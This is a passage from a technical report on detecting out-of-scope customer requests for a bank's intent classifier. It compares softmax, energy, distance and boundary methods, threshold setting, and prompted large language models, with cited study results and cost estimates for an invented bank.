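| Sum of exponentials | 413.5 | 20.6 |
| Highest probability | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Energy | −6.02 | −3.02 |

Each logit for the remark about card games is exactly 3 lower than the corresponding logit for the other message, so the two messages have the same probabilities. No threshold on the highest probability can separate them, but an energy threshold of −4.5 flags only the remark about card games.

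*VOLTA* (2026) notes that the softmax and energy scores are closely related. If we subtract the largest logit from every logit and then compute the energy, we get the logarithm of the highest softmax probability. The softmax score is thus an energy score without the information about how large the logits were.

Energy also treats overlapping intents differently from the softmax score. If the request about an agent and a retirement account has the logits (6, 6, 1), its highest probability is just under 0.50, but its energy is −6.70, which makes it look more familiar than the plain report of a lost card. A strong second intent lowers the softmax score but makes the request look more familiar by energy. Neither score is always better. In image tests, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that the softmax form suited one model and energy suited another.

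The weakness of energy is that ordinary training doesn't fix the level of the logits. The training formula uses only the percentages, so adding 10 to every logit of a message would lower its energy by 10 and leave the training error the same. Energy works because trained models tend to give familiar messages larger logits, but training doesn't guarantee this. The scale can also change when the bank retrains the model, so the bank has to set the threshold again. Even adding a fifty-first intent makes every energy slightly more negative if the other logits stay the same.

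### Distance from known messages

Embeddings allow a more direct check, namely whether the message lies near any message the classifier learned from. The Mahalanobis score, which Kimin Lee and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2018, measures the distance to the nearest intent's centre. Developers average the embeddings of each intent's training messages to get its centre $\mu_c$. They also compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how much the embeddings normally vary in each direction and which numbers vary together. For a new message with embedding $h$, the score is

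$$M(x) = \min_c \,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix makes a deviation count for less in directions where messages normally vary a lot. Suppose embeddings had only two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A message 3 units from the centre in the first number alone would score (3/2)², or 2.25. A message 1.5 units from the centre in the second number alone would score (1.5/0.5)², or 9, so it would count as more unusual despite being closer to the centre.

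The calculation is quick, since the bank stores only one centre per intent and one matrix, but estimating the matrix takes a lot of data. A BERT embedding typically has 768 numbers. With 50 intents and ten examples of each, the bank has 500 messages, which can vary in at most 450 independent directions once their centres are subtracted. That is fewer than 768, so the matrix has no inverse and the formula fails. The method can also fail with more data, and *CORE* (2026) lists a collapsing covariance matrix as its typical failure in high dimensions. One fix is to ignore how the numbers vary together and keep only the variance of each. Another is the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to a single centre calculated from all the messages. *SABRE* reports that this helps with near out-of-scope requests.

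The nearest-neighbour score uses no centres. It is the distance from the new message to the $k$-th closest training message:

$$D_k(x) = \lVert h(x) - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $h_{(k)}$ is the embedding of that training message. If $k$ is 1, a single stray training message can make everything near it look familiar. If $k$ is 10 and an intent has only eight examples, even a typical request for that intent is scored by its distance to a message from another intent.

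The bank has to store all its training embeddings and search them for each request. Embeddings of 768 numbers each for 100,000 messages take about 300 megabytes. *CORE* identifies the characteristic failure as hubness, in which a few messages in high dimensions become the nearest neighbours of many others, so out-of-scope requests can seem closer to known ones than they are.

All four scores can fail on a near out-of-scope request such as "Please block my late father's card." *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such failures have no easy fix, because a classifier learns only what distinguishes its known categories. Its uncertainty shows whether it can choose between those categories, but detection requires knowing whether the input comes from a different distribution. A bank needs to know whether the request is in scope, which an unfamiliar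 message can still be.

### New topics and new wording

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared the scores on two kinds of unfamiliar text, new topics and new wording, in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. For new topics, they withheld some categories from four collections, including CLINC150. For new wording, they kept the task the same but changed the source of the text, for example from short film reviews to long ones, or from abusive tweets to abusive online comments.

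They also computed the distance scores twice, with embeddings from the original RoBERTa model and with embeddings from the same model after they had trained it as a classifier. The table gives the share of unfamiliar texts each method caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar ones:

| Score | New topics | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 43% | 11% |
| Energy | 46% | 11% |
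| Mahalanobis, trained classifier | 66% | 19% |
| Mahalanobis, original model | 29% | 70% |
| Nearest neighbour, trained classifier | 67% | 19% |
| Nearest neighbour, original model | 36% | 71% |
| GNOME (combines both Mahalanobis scores) | 64% | 63% |

None of the existing methods detected both new topics and new wording well. Training pulls the messages of each category together, which leaves new topics outside the clusters but also discards information about style. During training, Chen and colleagues tested how well a sentence's length, and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, could be recovered from the embeddings. Both became harder to recover as detection of new wording declined.

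Their remedy, GNOME, computes both Mahalanobis distances, standardises each using its mean and standard deviation on familiar messages, and averages the two. Without this rescaling, the distance with the larger numbers would dominate the average. The system has to run two models for each message. GNOME is also slightly worse than the best specialised score in each column, as its developers acknowledge. Its results for new wording vary widely, from missing almost none of the long film reviews to missing 86% of the texts in the hardest test of abusive language.

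A bank may be better off keeping the two distances separate, because averaging them hides which one is unusual. The classifier's distance is more useful for finding requests that match no existing intent. A message that is unusual only by the original model's distance may be a known request in odd wording, which the software can often still handle. GNOME also offers no gain if the bank cares only about missing intents. On CLINC150, it caught 85% of the withheld topics, while the trained classifier's Mahalanobis score alone caught 88%.

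*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) tested eight scores on RoBERTa and found better results for nearest neighbours. Over six pairs of collections for each kind of change, the nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 0.97 for new topics and 0.92 for new wording. Energy beat the softmax score on new topics, 0.96 to 0.93, but both had about 0.82 on new wording. The nearest-neighbour score did better on new wording here than in Chen and colleagues' study, which also computed it with a trained classifier. The difference may come from the test data, which were reviews here and a mix of reviews and abusive language in Chen and colleagues' study.

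Even so, the nearest-neighbour score worked poorly on closely related topics. When the unfamiliar texts were headlines from other sections of the same news site, it flagged only about 26% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. Its AUROC was also low, at 0.68, for familiar headlines whose words had been shuffled into nonsense.

More recent comparisons mostly confirm that no score is best in every setting, although they use images. *TASTE* (2026) found that the ranking of methods depended strongly on the dataset, and *Open Horizons* (2025) found that it also depended on the model. Energy was the most consistent score across three image models, while the distance scores did poorly on two and narrowly led on the third, whose embeddings formed compact clusters. A bank should therefore run the comparison on its own classifier and messages, which takes little effort once it has a labelled test set.

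### Training a tighter boundary around each intent

If compact clusters make distances more useful, developers can train the model to produce them. Contrastive learning pulls messages with the same intent together and pushes the others away. For a message with embedding $h_i$ and another with the same intent, $h_p$, the training error is

$$\ell_{ip} = -\log \frac{e^{h_i \cdot h_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{h_i \cdot h_a/\tau}}$$

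The sum covers all the other messages in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest ones count. The error is small when $h_i$ is much more similar to $h_p$ than to messages with other intents.

Developers can then draw a boundary around each cluster. In ADB (adaptive decision boundary), a 2021 method by Hanlei Zhang, Hua Xu and Ting-En Lin, each intent's boundary is a ball around the cluster's centre, with its own radius. The ball grows when training messages of that intent fall outside it and shrinks when they lie inside, until the two effects balance. When a new message arrives, the system finds the nearest centre and flags the message if it lies outside that intent's ball.

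Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the balls with ellipsoids in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, because messages spread further in some directions than in others. They reran the competing methods on one platform with the same BERT model, which makes their comparison more reliable than most. These are accuracies on BANKING77 when the classifier knew 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and had to flag messages from the rest:

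| Method | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, threshold 0.5 | 40.4% | 53.8% | 74.2% |
| ADB (balls) | 81.5% | 79.4% | 80.7% |
| KNNCL (contrastive learning and a density score) | 85.7% | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Ellipsoids | 85.8% | 82.9% | 82.0% |

The softmax method looks bad partly because its threshold was fixed at 0.5 for every test. Its disadvantage also shrinks as more of the intents are known. A bank with 2% out-of-scope requests has a far smaller share of them than the tests in the right-hand column, so a method's accuracy there depends mostly on how well it handles ordinary requests.

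The best boundary size also changes with the mix. In a test on CLINC150, Zou and colleagues set each ball to cover a fixed share of its intent's training messages. Covering 97.5% worked best when the classifier was trained on a quarter of the intents, and covering all the messages worked best when it was trained on half or more. When out-of-scope requests are rare, most of the requests a tight boundary rejects are in scope.

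Ellipsoids need more training examples than balls because a ball has only one radius, while each of these ellipsoids has a 768 × 768 matrix, or nearly 590,000 numbers. The method therefore adds artificial out-of-scope examples, made by mixing the embeddings of messages from three different intents. Without these examples and the training rule built on them, the F1 score with a quarter of CLINC150's intents known fell from 84.5 to 37.4. Replacing contrastive learning with ordinary training lowered the score by only about one point.

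A larger language model didn't help either. With a quarter of the intents in BANKING77 known, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 83.7% when the researchers took the embeddings from a trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

Messages with the same intent can also form more than one cluster. Some customers who report a lost card may mention a theft and others a washing machine, and the average of the two groups may lie where there are no messages. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) therefore gives each intent two centres. Each centre's radius is the average distance to its training messages plus a multiple of the standard deviation of those distances, and the system flags a message that lies outside every radius. The embedding model has only 22 million parameters and needs no further training.

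On BANKING77 with 75% of the intents known, their system had an F1 score of 86.5 for out-of-scope requests, against 69.4 for DA-ADB, a refinement of ADB. For the known intents, however, it scored 70.3 against DA-ADB's 85.9. Xu and colleagues blame the separate models that choose the intent after the boundary check, and suggest replacing them. That is plausible, because a system with such a high out-of-scope score can have wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the known-intent requests. But a bank that adopted the whole system would handle ordinary requests worse than with DA-ADB.

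### DROID and its results on banking messages

Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) combined artificial outliers with a plain softmax threshold in *DROID*. The system turns each message into two embeddings, one from a general-purpose sentence encoder and one from an encoder that the researchers first adapted to the subject by training it on unlabelled sentences with words removed. Both encoders then stay fixed, and a small network with about 1.56 million trainable parameters combines the embeddings and outputs a percentage for each intent and for an extra "out of scope" class.

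The extra class learns from two sources. The researchers mixed embeddings from two different intents in random proportions,

$$h^{\text{out}} = \theta h_\beta + (1-\theta) h_\alpha, \quad 0 \le \theta \le 1$$

and added questions from SQuAD, the collection based on Wikipedia articles. They used about 500 examples of each kind per round of training. In use, the system accepts the top intent only if its percentage is at least 70%.

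These are the F1 scores on BANKING77, with DA-ADB for comparison:

| Intents known | DROID, known intents | DROID, out of scope | DA-ADB, known intents | DA-ADB, out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85.0 | 96.6 | 73.1 | 86.6 |
| 50% | 87.9 | 94.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| 75% | 89.1 | 91.2 | 85.9 | 69.4 |

The improvement in the out-of-scope column is probably smaller than it looks. Rashwan and colleagues added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope messages to the test, and nearly all of these have little to do with banking. They made up about a third of the out-of-scope messages when 25% of the intents were known and about 60% when 75% were known. DROID's lead over DA-ADB grows with that share, from 10 points to 22.

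DA-ADB may not have been tested on the same messages. Xu and colleagues split BANKING77 differently and don't mention adding messages from CLINC150, yet most of their figures for the older methods match those in *DROID* to two decimal places. At least one of the papers probably took these figures from earlier work. DROID may still be better than DA-ADB, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

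The test of different encoders is more informative for a bank because the same researchers produced every version. With a quarter of BANKING77's intents known, a version whose second encoder had been adapted to CLINC150's requests scored 90.8 on known intents, while a version with a general RoBERTa encoder scored 65.6. A bank has far more unlabelled messages than labelled ones, and adapting an encoder to the unlabelled messages may be an easier way to improve the classifier than adopting a new kind of boundary.

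### Setting the threshold on held-out messages

Every method except the learned boundaries needs a threshold, and a bank can set one with in-scope messages alone. It scores labelled messages held out from both training and the final test, then sorts them from most to least unfamiliar. If it has 2,000 and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, it places the threshold just below the score of the hundredth message. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, sets all its thresholds this way, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Training messages are unsuitable because the model has already fitted them, and a nearest-neighbour search would match each one to itself at a distance of zero.

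With 2,000 messages, the true false-alarm rate could easily be from 4% to 6%, which is about 3,900 to 5,900 false alarms a week for the invented bank at launch. This method controls only false alarms. To measure how many out-of-scope requests the threshold catches, the bank needs examples of them.

If the bank has such examples, it can use them to choose the threshold, but common formulas assume the wrong mix of ordinary and out-of-scope requests. Yilmaz and Toraman maximised Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. Suppose one threshold gives a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a looser one gives 90% and 14%. J is slightly higher for the looser threshold, at 0.76 against 0.75. At launch, however, the looser threshold would catch only 200 more out-of-scope requests a week and wrongly flag 8,820 more ordinary ones. The bank should weight each kind of error by how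 often it would occur in its own traffic and by the costs in its hand-over rule.

*DROID* has the same problem in a less obvious form. Rashwan and colleagues write that they chose the threshold by maximising accuracy on in-scope messages only. But raising the threshold can never correct a wrong answer to an in-scope message, so this search would never need a threshold above zero. Their description of the experiments explains the 70% threshold, because it shows that the validation data also contained unrelated questions (221 alongside 234 banking messages in one setting). A threshold that is best when about half the messages are unrelated will be too strict for a bank where 2% are out of scope.

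### Why the false-alarm rate changes after launch

A threshold stays where the bank put it, while the scores of ordinary requests move. Suppose the invented bank's new microphone button accounts for 20% of in-scope requests, and the system wrongly flags 25% of these rambling transcripts. It still flags 5% of typed requests, so the overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 9\%$$

False alarms rise from 4,900 to 8,820 a week, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

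The rate of wrongly flagged in-scope requests can rise even if customers word their requests as before. Suppose the system wrongly flags 20% of messages about declined card payments and about 4.5% of other in-scope requests. If declined payments make up 3% of in-scope requests, the overall rate is about 5%. If an outage raises their share to 20%, the overall rate becomes 7.6%. Customers with a declined card then wait longest for staff on the day that most of them write. Separate thresholds for each intent would reduce this effect, if the bank has enough held-out messages to set them.

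Formal guarantees don't solve the problem, because conformal prediction, which derives error limits from held-out data, also normally assumes that new messages resemble that data.

A threshold that adjusts itself can hide new demand from staff. For example, if the system always flagged the most unfamiliar 6.5% of the week's messages, the share it flagged at launch, it would still flag 6,500 messages when the new product triples the number of out-of-scope requests. A fixed threshold would flag 9,500. A safer way to update the threshold is to label a fresh random sample, keep the in-scope messages and repeat the original calculation with those. Rashwan and colleagues list DROID's fixed threshold among its limitations and suggest one that adapts to the uncertainty of each message or to the mix of intents.

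### Limits on a production platform

Some of these methods are too slow or too large for a company that runs assistants for many clients. When Qian and colleagues described IBM's platform, it had more than 10,000 customers and ran over 100,000 models. Customers expected it to handle more than 1,000 intents and 10,000 training examples. The out-of-scope detector had to train within a minute because designers improve an assistant by trial and error and want to see the effect of each change. For each query, spell-checking, intent classification, out-of-scope detection and the recognition of names and dates together had to finish within 10 milliseconds.

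These limits make it hard to train a separate BERT model and hundreds of matrices for each client. A bank with only one classifier is less constrained because it can train overnight. Running two models for GNOME would also be practical if each took about 2.4 milliseconds, as RoBERTa did in Rodrigues and Vas's measurements.

IBM's platform uses a nearest-neighbour score to adjust the classifier's confidence. For each training message, it stores a blend of the message's embedding and the average embedding for its intent. It then finds the stored example closest to a new query and lowers the classifier's confidence according to the distance. If the designer marked that example as out of scope, it lowers the confidence further. A large distance doesn't automatically reject the query, so the platform can still accept an unusually worded request if the classifier is very confident. In 99% of cases,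 the detector trained within 30 seconds and took up no more than 70 megabytes.

On average across test sets built from eight public collections, this method caught 79% of out-of-scope queries, compared with 65% for a threshold on the classifier's highest confidence, with about the same accuracy on in-scope queries. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* also uses three small and uneven collections to represent real clients' data. On these, the method caught 55% of out-of-scope queries, compared with 44% for the threshold, but accuracy on in-scope queries fell from 75% to 69%.

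Qian and colleagues also tested the common fix of adding "something else" as an extra intent. It caught 93% of out-of-scope queries from the same subject area as its training examples, but only 33% of those from other subjects. IBM's method caught 81% of the first group and 71% of the second. The researchers are also wary of artificial outliers, because a model may learn accidental features of how developers made them.

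Before customers saw the new detector, IBM ran it on a random 10% of live traffic for months. For more than 85% of queries, the top confidence score changed by less than 10%. This showed that clients' existing rules, such as handing a customer to an agent when confidence falls below a certain level, would mostly keep working. The comparison didn't measure accuracy, which would have required people to label the queries.

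The platform's default threshold is 0.2, and only a small fraction of designers try to change it. Sharing one default across thousands of assistants keeps maintenance costs low, but it can't reflect what a missed fraud report costs a particular bank. A bank that buys its assistant should find out what the default is and test it on its own customers' messages before launch.

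## Using a large language model to recognise unfamiliar requests

A trained classifier learns only to tell the bank's own intents apart, so its scores don't reliably show when a request matches none of them. A large language model has learned from text on a much wider range of subjects. A bank could describe its intents to such a model, let it answer "none of these", and do without a separate detector. Whether this works depends on how much of the difficulty in recognising unfamiliar requests comes from a lack of general knowledge.

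### The best case for a prompted model

Given the request "Please block my late father's card", a large language model could reject the obvious card-blocking intent without having any examples of bereavement requests. It has learned that "late" can mean dead and that a bank shouldn't send a dead customer a new card.

The most favourable recent figures come from Rodrigues and Vas, who tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries. The model received only the names of the intents and the option of answering "oos". RoBERTa had trained on labelled examples, including some out-of-scope ones. The false-alarm rates are approximate and follow from the published recall and F1 scores. The last four rows apply these results to the invented bank:

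| | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | RoBERTa, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope recall | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| In-scope queries classified correctly | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| False-alarm rate | About 3.5% | About 0.2% |
| Caught per week at launch | 1,712 | 1,162 |
| False alarms per week at launch | About 3,440 | About 240 |
| Caught per week after the new product | 5,136 | 3,486 |
| False alarms per week after the new product | About 3,300 | About 230 |

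If a hand-over costs £5 and an error £20, Claude's flags would save the bank about £8,500 a week at launch, and RoBERTa's about £16,200. After the new product arrives, Claude's would save about £60,500 a week, and RoBERTa's about £51,100. The bank could make RoBERTa flag more readily, so the gap in recall doesn't prove that Claude is better at telling unfamiliar requests from familiar ones.

Claude also chose the wrong intent more often than RoBERTa, for about 7% of in-scope queries compared with about 4%, not counting false alarms. At the invented bank, this would cause roughly 3,500 more wrong actions a week, which would cost far more than the better detection saves. Even on these results, the bank should keep RoBERTa for choosing intents and use Claude only to catch requests that fit none of them.

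Broad knowledge may also help with unfamiliar wording. Rodrigues and Vas turned 120 queries into artificial speech, added noise and transcribed the recordings with speech-recognition software. At the loudest noise level, the transcripts had a word error rate of about 29%. Claude's accuracy fell from 98.3% on clean speech to 92.5% at that level, and a simple word-based classifier's fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. They didn't report RoBERTa's results on these transcripts, so a trained language model such as RoBERTa might do as well as Claude.

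### From ChatGPT to GPT-4o

CLINC150's out-of-scope queries provide little evidence of how well a model recognises near out-of-scope requests, and early results on those requests were poor. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, the names of some of BANKING77's intents and tested it on messages from all of them. When ChatGPT had three-quarters of the names, it caught 15.6% of the out-of-scope messages, while a trained detector caught 85.7%.

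ChatGPT recognised unfamiliar requests much better when the list of intents was short. With five intents and five examples of each, it caught 88.9% of unfamiliar requests, almost as many as the trained detector. With 40 intents, it caught 32.8%, and giving it fewer examples helped. With all 150 of CLINC150's intents, about 8.5% of its answers were neither a listed intent nor "unknown".

Sali and Toraman repeated this kind of test with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They withheld half the intents in six collections, including BANKING77 and the real banking application. To stop the model from inventing labels, they presented each intent and the "fallback" option as a tool (a function the model can call) and required the model to call one.

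They also tried a hybrid method in which a small trained classifier proposes an intent and GPT-4o accepts or rejects it. One prompt for this check was neutral, one told the model to be sceptical, and one added examples from the classifier's second and third choices for contrast. The table gives the recall for withheld intents and the average F1 score for known ones:

| Method | BANKING77, recall | BANKING77, known intents | Banking application, recall | Banking application, known intents |
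|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier, threshold 0.9 | 42.5% | 92.7 | 81.7% | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o, intent names only | 66.0% | 77.2 | 84.9% | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o, up to 45 examples per intent | 53.9% | 90.7 | 84.5% | 90.2 |
| Neutral check by GPT-4o | 62.7% | 93.0 | 84.6% | 87.3 |
| Sceptical check by GPT-4o | 84.0% | 89.7 | 94.0% | 81.4 |
| Check with contrasting examples | 70.7% | 93.3 | 89.6% | 87.7 |

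Sali and Toraman report an out-of-scope F1 score of 61.1 and a recall of 42.5% for the small classifier on BANKING77. At least one of these figures must be slightly wrong, because with that recall the F1 score couldn't exceed 59.6 even if there were no false alarms.

On the real banking data, GPT-4o with examples caught only a few more out-of-scope messages than the small classifier, but it handled known intents far better. The classifier was trained on only about ten examples per intent, so a bank with thousands of labelled messages would probably gain less from using GPT-4o.

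In the hybrid method, the wording of the prompt works like a threshold. Replacing the neutral check with the sceptical one raised recall on BANKING77 by 21 points and lowered the score for known intents by about 3. A bank can try several prompts on held-out messages, but it can't adjust wording as precisely as a number to set, for example, a 5% false-alarm rate.

None of these methods would be precise enough for the invented bank at launch, because flagging is worthwhile only if more than 25% of flagged requests are really out of scope. Assuming half the test messages from the banking application were out of scope, GPT-4o with examples wrongly flagged about 9% of in-scope messages, and the check with contrasting examples about 13%. At launch, when only 2% of the bank's requests are out of scope, precision would be about 17% for GPT-4o with examples and 12% for the check with contrasting examples.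 When the out-of-scope share rises to 6%, precision rises to about 38% and 31%, and both methods become worthwhile.

The length of the list still mattered for GPT-4o, but less than for ChatGPT. When Sali and Toraman increased the number of known CLINC150 intents from 37 to 112, GPT-4o's recall with ten examples per intent fell from 91.0% to 78.1%. The neutral check's recall fell only from 97.9% to 94.9%, probably because GPT-4o judged only one proposed intent, however long the list was. However, if the classifier proposes the wrong intent for an in-scope request, correctly rejecting that intent makes the request look out of scope.

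### Asking about outliers or offering "unknown"

A prompt can also ask separately whether a request is unfamiliar. In *Prompting for the Unknown* (2026), Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology compared two approaches. An implicit prompt asks which intent a message belongs to and allows the answer "unknown". An explicit prompt asks only whether the message is an outlier. If it isn't, the system needs a second prompt to choose the intent.

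The researchers tested four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64, a collection of requests to a home assistant. Each prompt included the five labelled examples most similar to the new message and an instruction to reason step by step. They also made a version of each prompt with five examples of unknown messages. To compare the prompts, they withheld 20% of the classes and ran every combination of model and collection five times, which gave 60 results per prompt.

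Implicit prompts had higher precision in nearly every matched comparison, while explicit prompts had higher recall. Grote and colleagues suggest that asking a model about outliers makes it more likely to report one. They contradict themselves on whether examples of unknown messages help the explicit prompt. They say the version without these examples had the best recall and F1, but also that adding them improves both.

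For a bank with few out-of-scope requests, the implicit prompt is the better default because it raises fewer false alarms. The explicit question makes more sense just before an action the bank can't easily undo, because missing an out-of-scope request there does far more harm than an unnecessary hand-over.

The researchers then varied the share of unknown classes from 0% to 60% and compared the prompted models with three classifiers trained on five examples per class. The two groups performed similarly overall. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) were among the best, while Llama 3.1 (8 billion) was the weakest of the prompted models.

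### What the different errors mean for combining models

Grote and colleagues also checked whether the two groups made mistakes on the same messages. They compared the majority vote of the prompted models with that of the trained classifiers:

| | Messages from known classes | Messages from unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84.6% | 19.4% |
| Only the prompted models right | 8.3% | 22.6% |
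| Only the trained classifiers right | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Both wrong | 5.4% | 39.4% |

The phi coefficient measures the overlap. If $a$ is the share that both get right, $d$ the share that both get wrong, and $b$ and $c$ the shares that only one gets right, then

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The measure of overlap between the errors is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. It was 0.50 for known classes and 0.14 for unknown ones.

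On known classes, the trained classifiers were wrong about 14% of the time overall, but about 76% of the time when the prompted models were wrong. The messages that both groups got wrong are probably hard for any model, or have doubtful labels. On unknown classes, the trained classifiers were wrong 62% of the time overall and 68% of the time when the prompted models were wrong, so the two groups' errors on these classes are almost independent.

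A bank could flag a message if either kind of model would flag it. Recall on unknown classes would then rise from 42.0% for the prompted models alone to 60.6%. If the bank required both to agree, recall would fall to 19.4%. Even flagging when either model does would miss 39.4% of unknown messages, so a low phi doesn't mean that one model will catch most of what the other misses.

The generous rule also adds false alarms. At launch, the second model would catch 372 more out-of-scope requests a week at the invented bank, saving £7,440. That would pay for 1,488 additional hand-overs, including the 372 for the requests caught, so the rule is worthwhile only if it adds no more than 1,116 false alarms, or about 1.1% of in-scope requests. Grote and colleagues didn't test a combined system, and their table doesn't show how many errors on known classes were false alarms.

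### Why newer models may still struggle

No study appears to have tested a model released in 2026 on near out-of-scope banking requests. Current models may well do better than GPT-4o, which is now old, because models improved quickly before it. Sali and Toraman compare GPT-4o's out-of-scope F1 score of 71.6 on BANKING77 with 33.8 for GPT-3.5, although the prompts and the withheld intents differed.

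However, a model can't infer from general ability alone where a particular bank draws the line between intents. In *TRACER*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled intent for only 81.0% of BANKING77's 3,080 test messages when given the intents' names and no "none of these" option. BERT had reached 93.7% in 2020 after training on labelled messages. Some of BANKING77's labels are doubtful, but a trained classifier can learn the habits of the people who applied them, while a model given only the names has no examples to learn from. Similarly, the bank has to decide whether "block a card" covers a dead relative's card and include that decision in its instructions to the model.

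A bank that runs an open model itself can use the model's internal activity to recognise unfamiliar requests, instead of asking the model a question. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear detector on one internal layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They divided BANKING77 into 38 known and 39 unknown intents. When set to catch 95% of out-of-scope messages, the detector wrongly flagged about 18% of in-scope messages, compared with 83% for a Mahalanobis score. The comparison favours the linear detector because it was trained on labelled out-of-scope messages, apparently from the same 39 intents. It might therefore be worse at detecting a new kind of request after launch.

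*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a detector that doesn't need examples of out-of-scope requests. It tracks how a message's features change from one layer of a language model to the next. The detector was much worse at recognising out-of-scope requests that resembled in-scope ones than those that did not, because different intents activated many of the same features. A model's internal activity may therefore not clearly separate requests on the bank's list from other requests unless someone supplies examples of the latter.

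### Passing only uncertain messages to a large model

Sali and Toraman's hybrid sends every message to GPT-4o. They suggest that a bank could save time and money by sending only the messages the small classifier is uncertain about. Zaera, Popa and colleagues had already built such a system, described in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), for a company whose assistant handles tens of thousands of interactions a day.

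A small BERT-type classifier first predicts the message's intent. A second component tries to reconstruct the message's embedding from typical embeddings in the training data, and a large reconstruction error indicates an unfamiliar message. If the error is below a threshold, the system accepts the classifier's prediction. Otherwise, it sends the message to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with descriptions of the classifier's top three intents. The large model picks one of these or labels the message out of scope.

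The researchers gave the large model extra training without using any real out-of-scope messages. They took five messages per intent and used each twice. In one copy, the options came from the classifier and the right answer was the message's true intent. In the other, all three options were wrong and the right answer was "out of scope". These are the overall F1 scores on 6,492 real messages from one of the company's own systems, sorted into 42 intents:

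| Messages sent to the large model | Without extra training | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| A moderate number | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| Many | 79.0 | 85.3 |
| All | 74.8 | 85.0 |

Without extra training, the large model did more harm the more messages it received, presumably because it replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Extra training raised its out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% when it received every message, while precision stayed at about 51%. Even with extra training, sending it every message was no better than sending it a moderate number.

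The design's weakness is that a message never reaches the large model if the first stage confidently misclassifies it. In three public collections of real chatbot messages, Zaera and colleagues' system passed on between 70% and 98% of out-of-scope messages, depending on the collection and threshold. The first stage gave the other 2% to 30% an ordinary intent without a check by the large model. The system also failed to pass on between 3% and 60% of the in-scope messages that the classifier had misclassified.

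If $r$ is the share of out-of-scope requests that the first stage passes on, and $R_L$ is the large model's recall on those, the whole system has a recall of

$$R = r\,R_L$$

If each stage catches 80% of unfamiliar requests, the system catches only 64%. The requests it misses are likely to be the ones most like ordinary requests, such as the one about the late father's card. In the Karlsruhe results, the system would have caught just 19.4% of the unknown messages if the prompted models had checked only those that the trained classifiers flagged. A bank would use a looser threshold for passing messages on than for rejecting them, which would reduce the number of missed requests but not eliminate them.

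Xu and colleagues object that decisions about which messages to pass to the large model become unstable when requests change. They don't test this, but it is plausible. If the invented bank adds a microphone button, many more messages could go to the large model because they are rambling transcripts, while new requests that resemble old ones would stay with the small classifier.

The savings hardly justify this risk for a bank of this size. *TRACER*, which uses a similar design, puts the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about $2.60 per thousand messages, or $260 a week for the invented bank. In its strictest setting, a cheap classifier handled more than 83% of BANKING77's messages and matched the large model's answer on 96% of those. At that rate, the bank's weekly bill would fall to about $44, saving about $216, which is less than the £500 cost of one missed fraud report.

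The gain in speed is larger. In Rodrigues and Vas's measurements, Claude Haiku took nearly 1.8 seconds or longer for one request in twenty. A bank could still have the large model check every message that is about to trigger a costly action, however confident the small classifier is. It could also send the large model a random sample of the other messages that the small classifier labels confidently, to estimate how many of those labels are wrong.

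*TRACER* shows another risk, because its cheap classifier learns from the large model's answers instead of labels from staff. On CLINC150, the classifier learned to reproduce seven labels that the large model had invented. It matched the large model on 95.2% of the messages used to approve it but on only 93.0% of the test messages, below the 95% target. The gap could be much wider after a new product launch.

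### When the model itself changes

A supplier that hosts the model may retire it, and a replacement could catch far fewer out-of-scope messages. In Sali and Toraman's tests, with the same prompt listing CLINC150's intents by name, GPT-4o caught 81.3% of these messages, Gemini 1.5 Flash 54.8% and Llama 3.1 55.5%. When the models only had to check the small classifier's choice, all three caught between 95% and 97%. Asking this narrower question therefore also makes a bank less dependent on one supplier's model.

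The same model can also give different answers to the same message. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable word. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models 16 times in each of several conditions. The tasks were answering questions about companies' financial filings, summarising information for clients and writing database queries.

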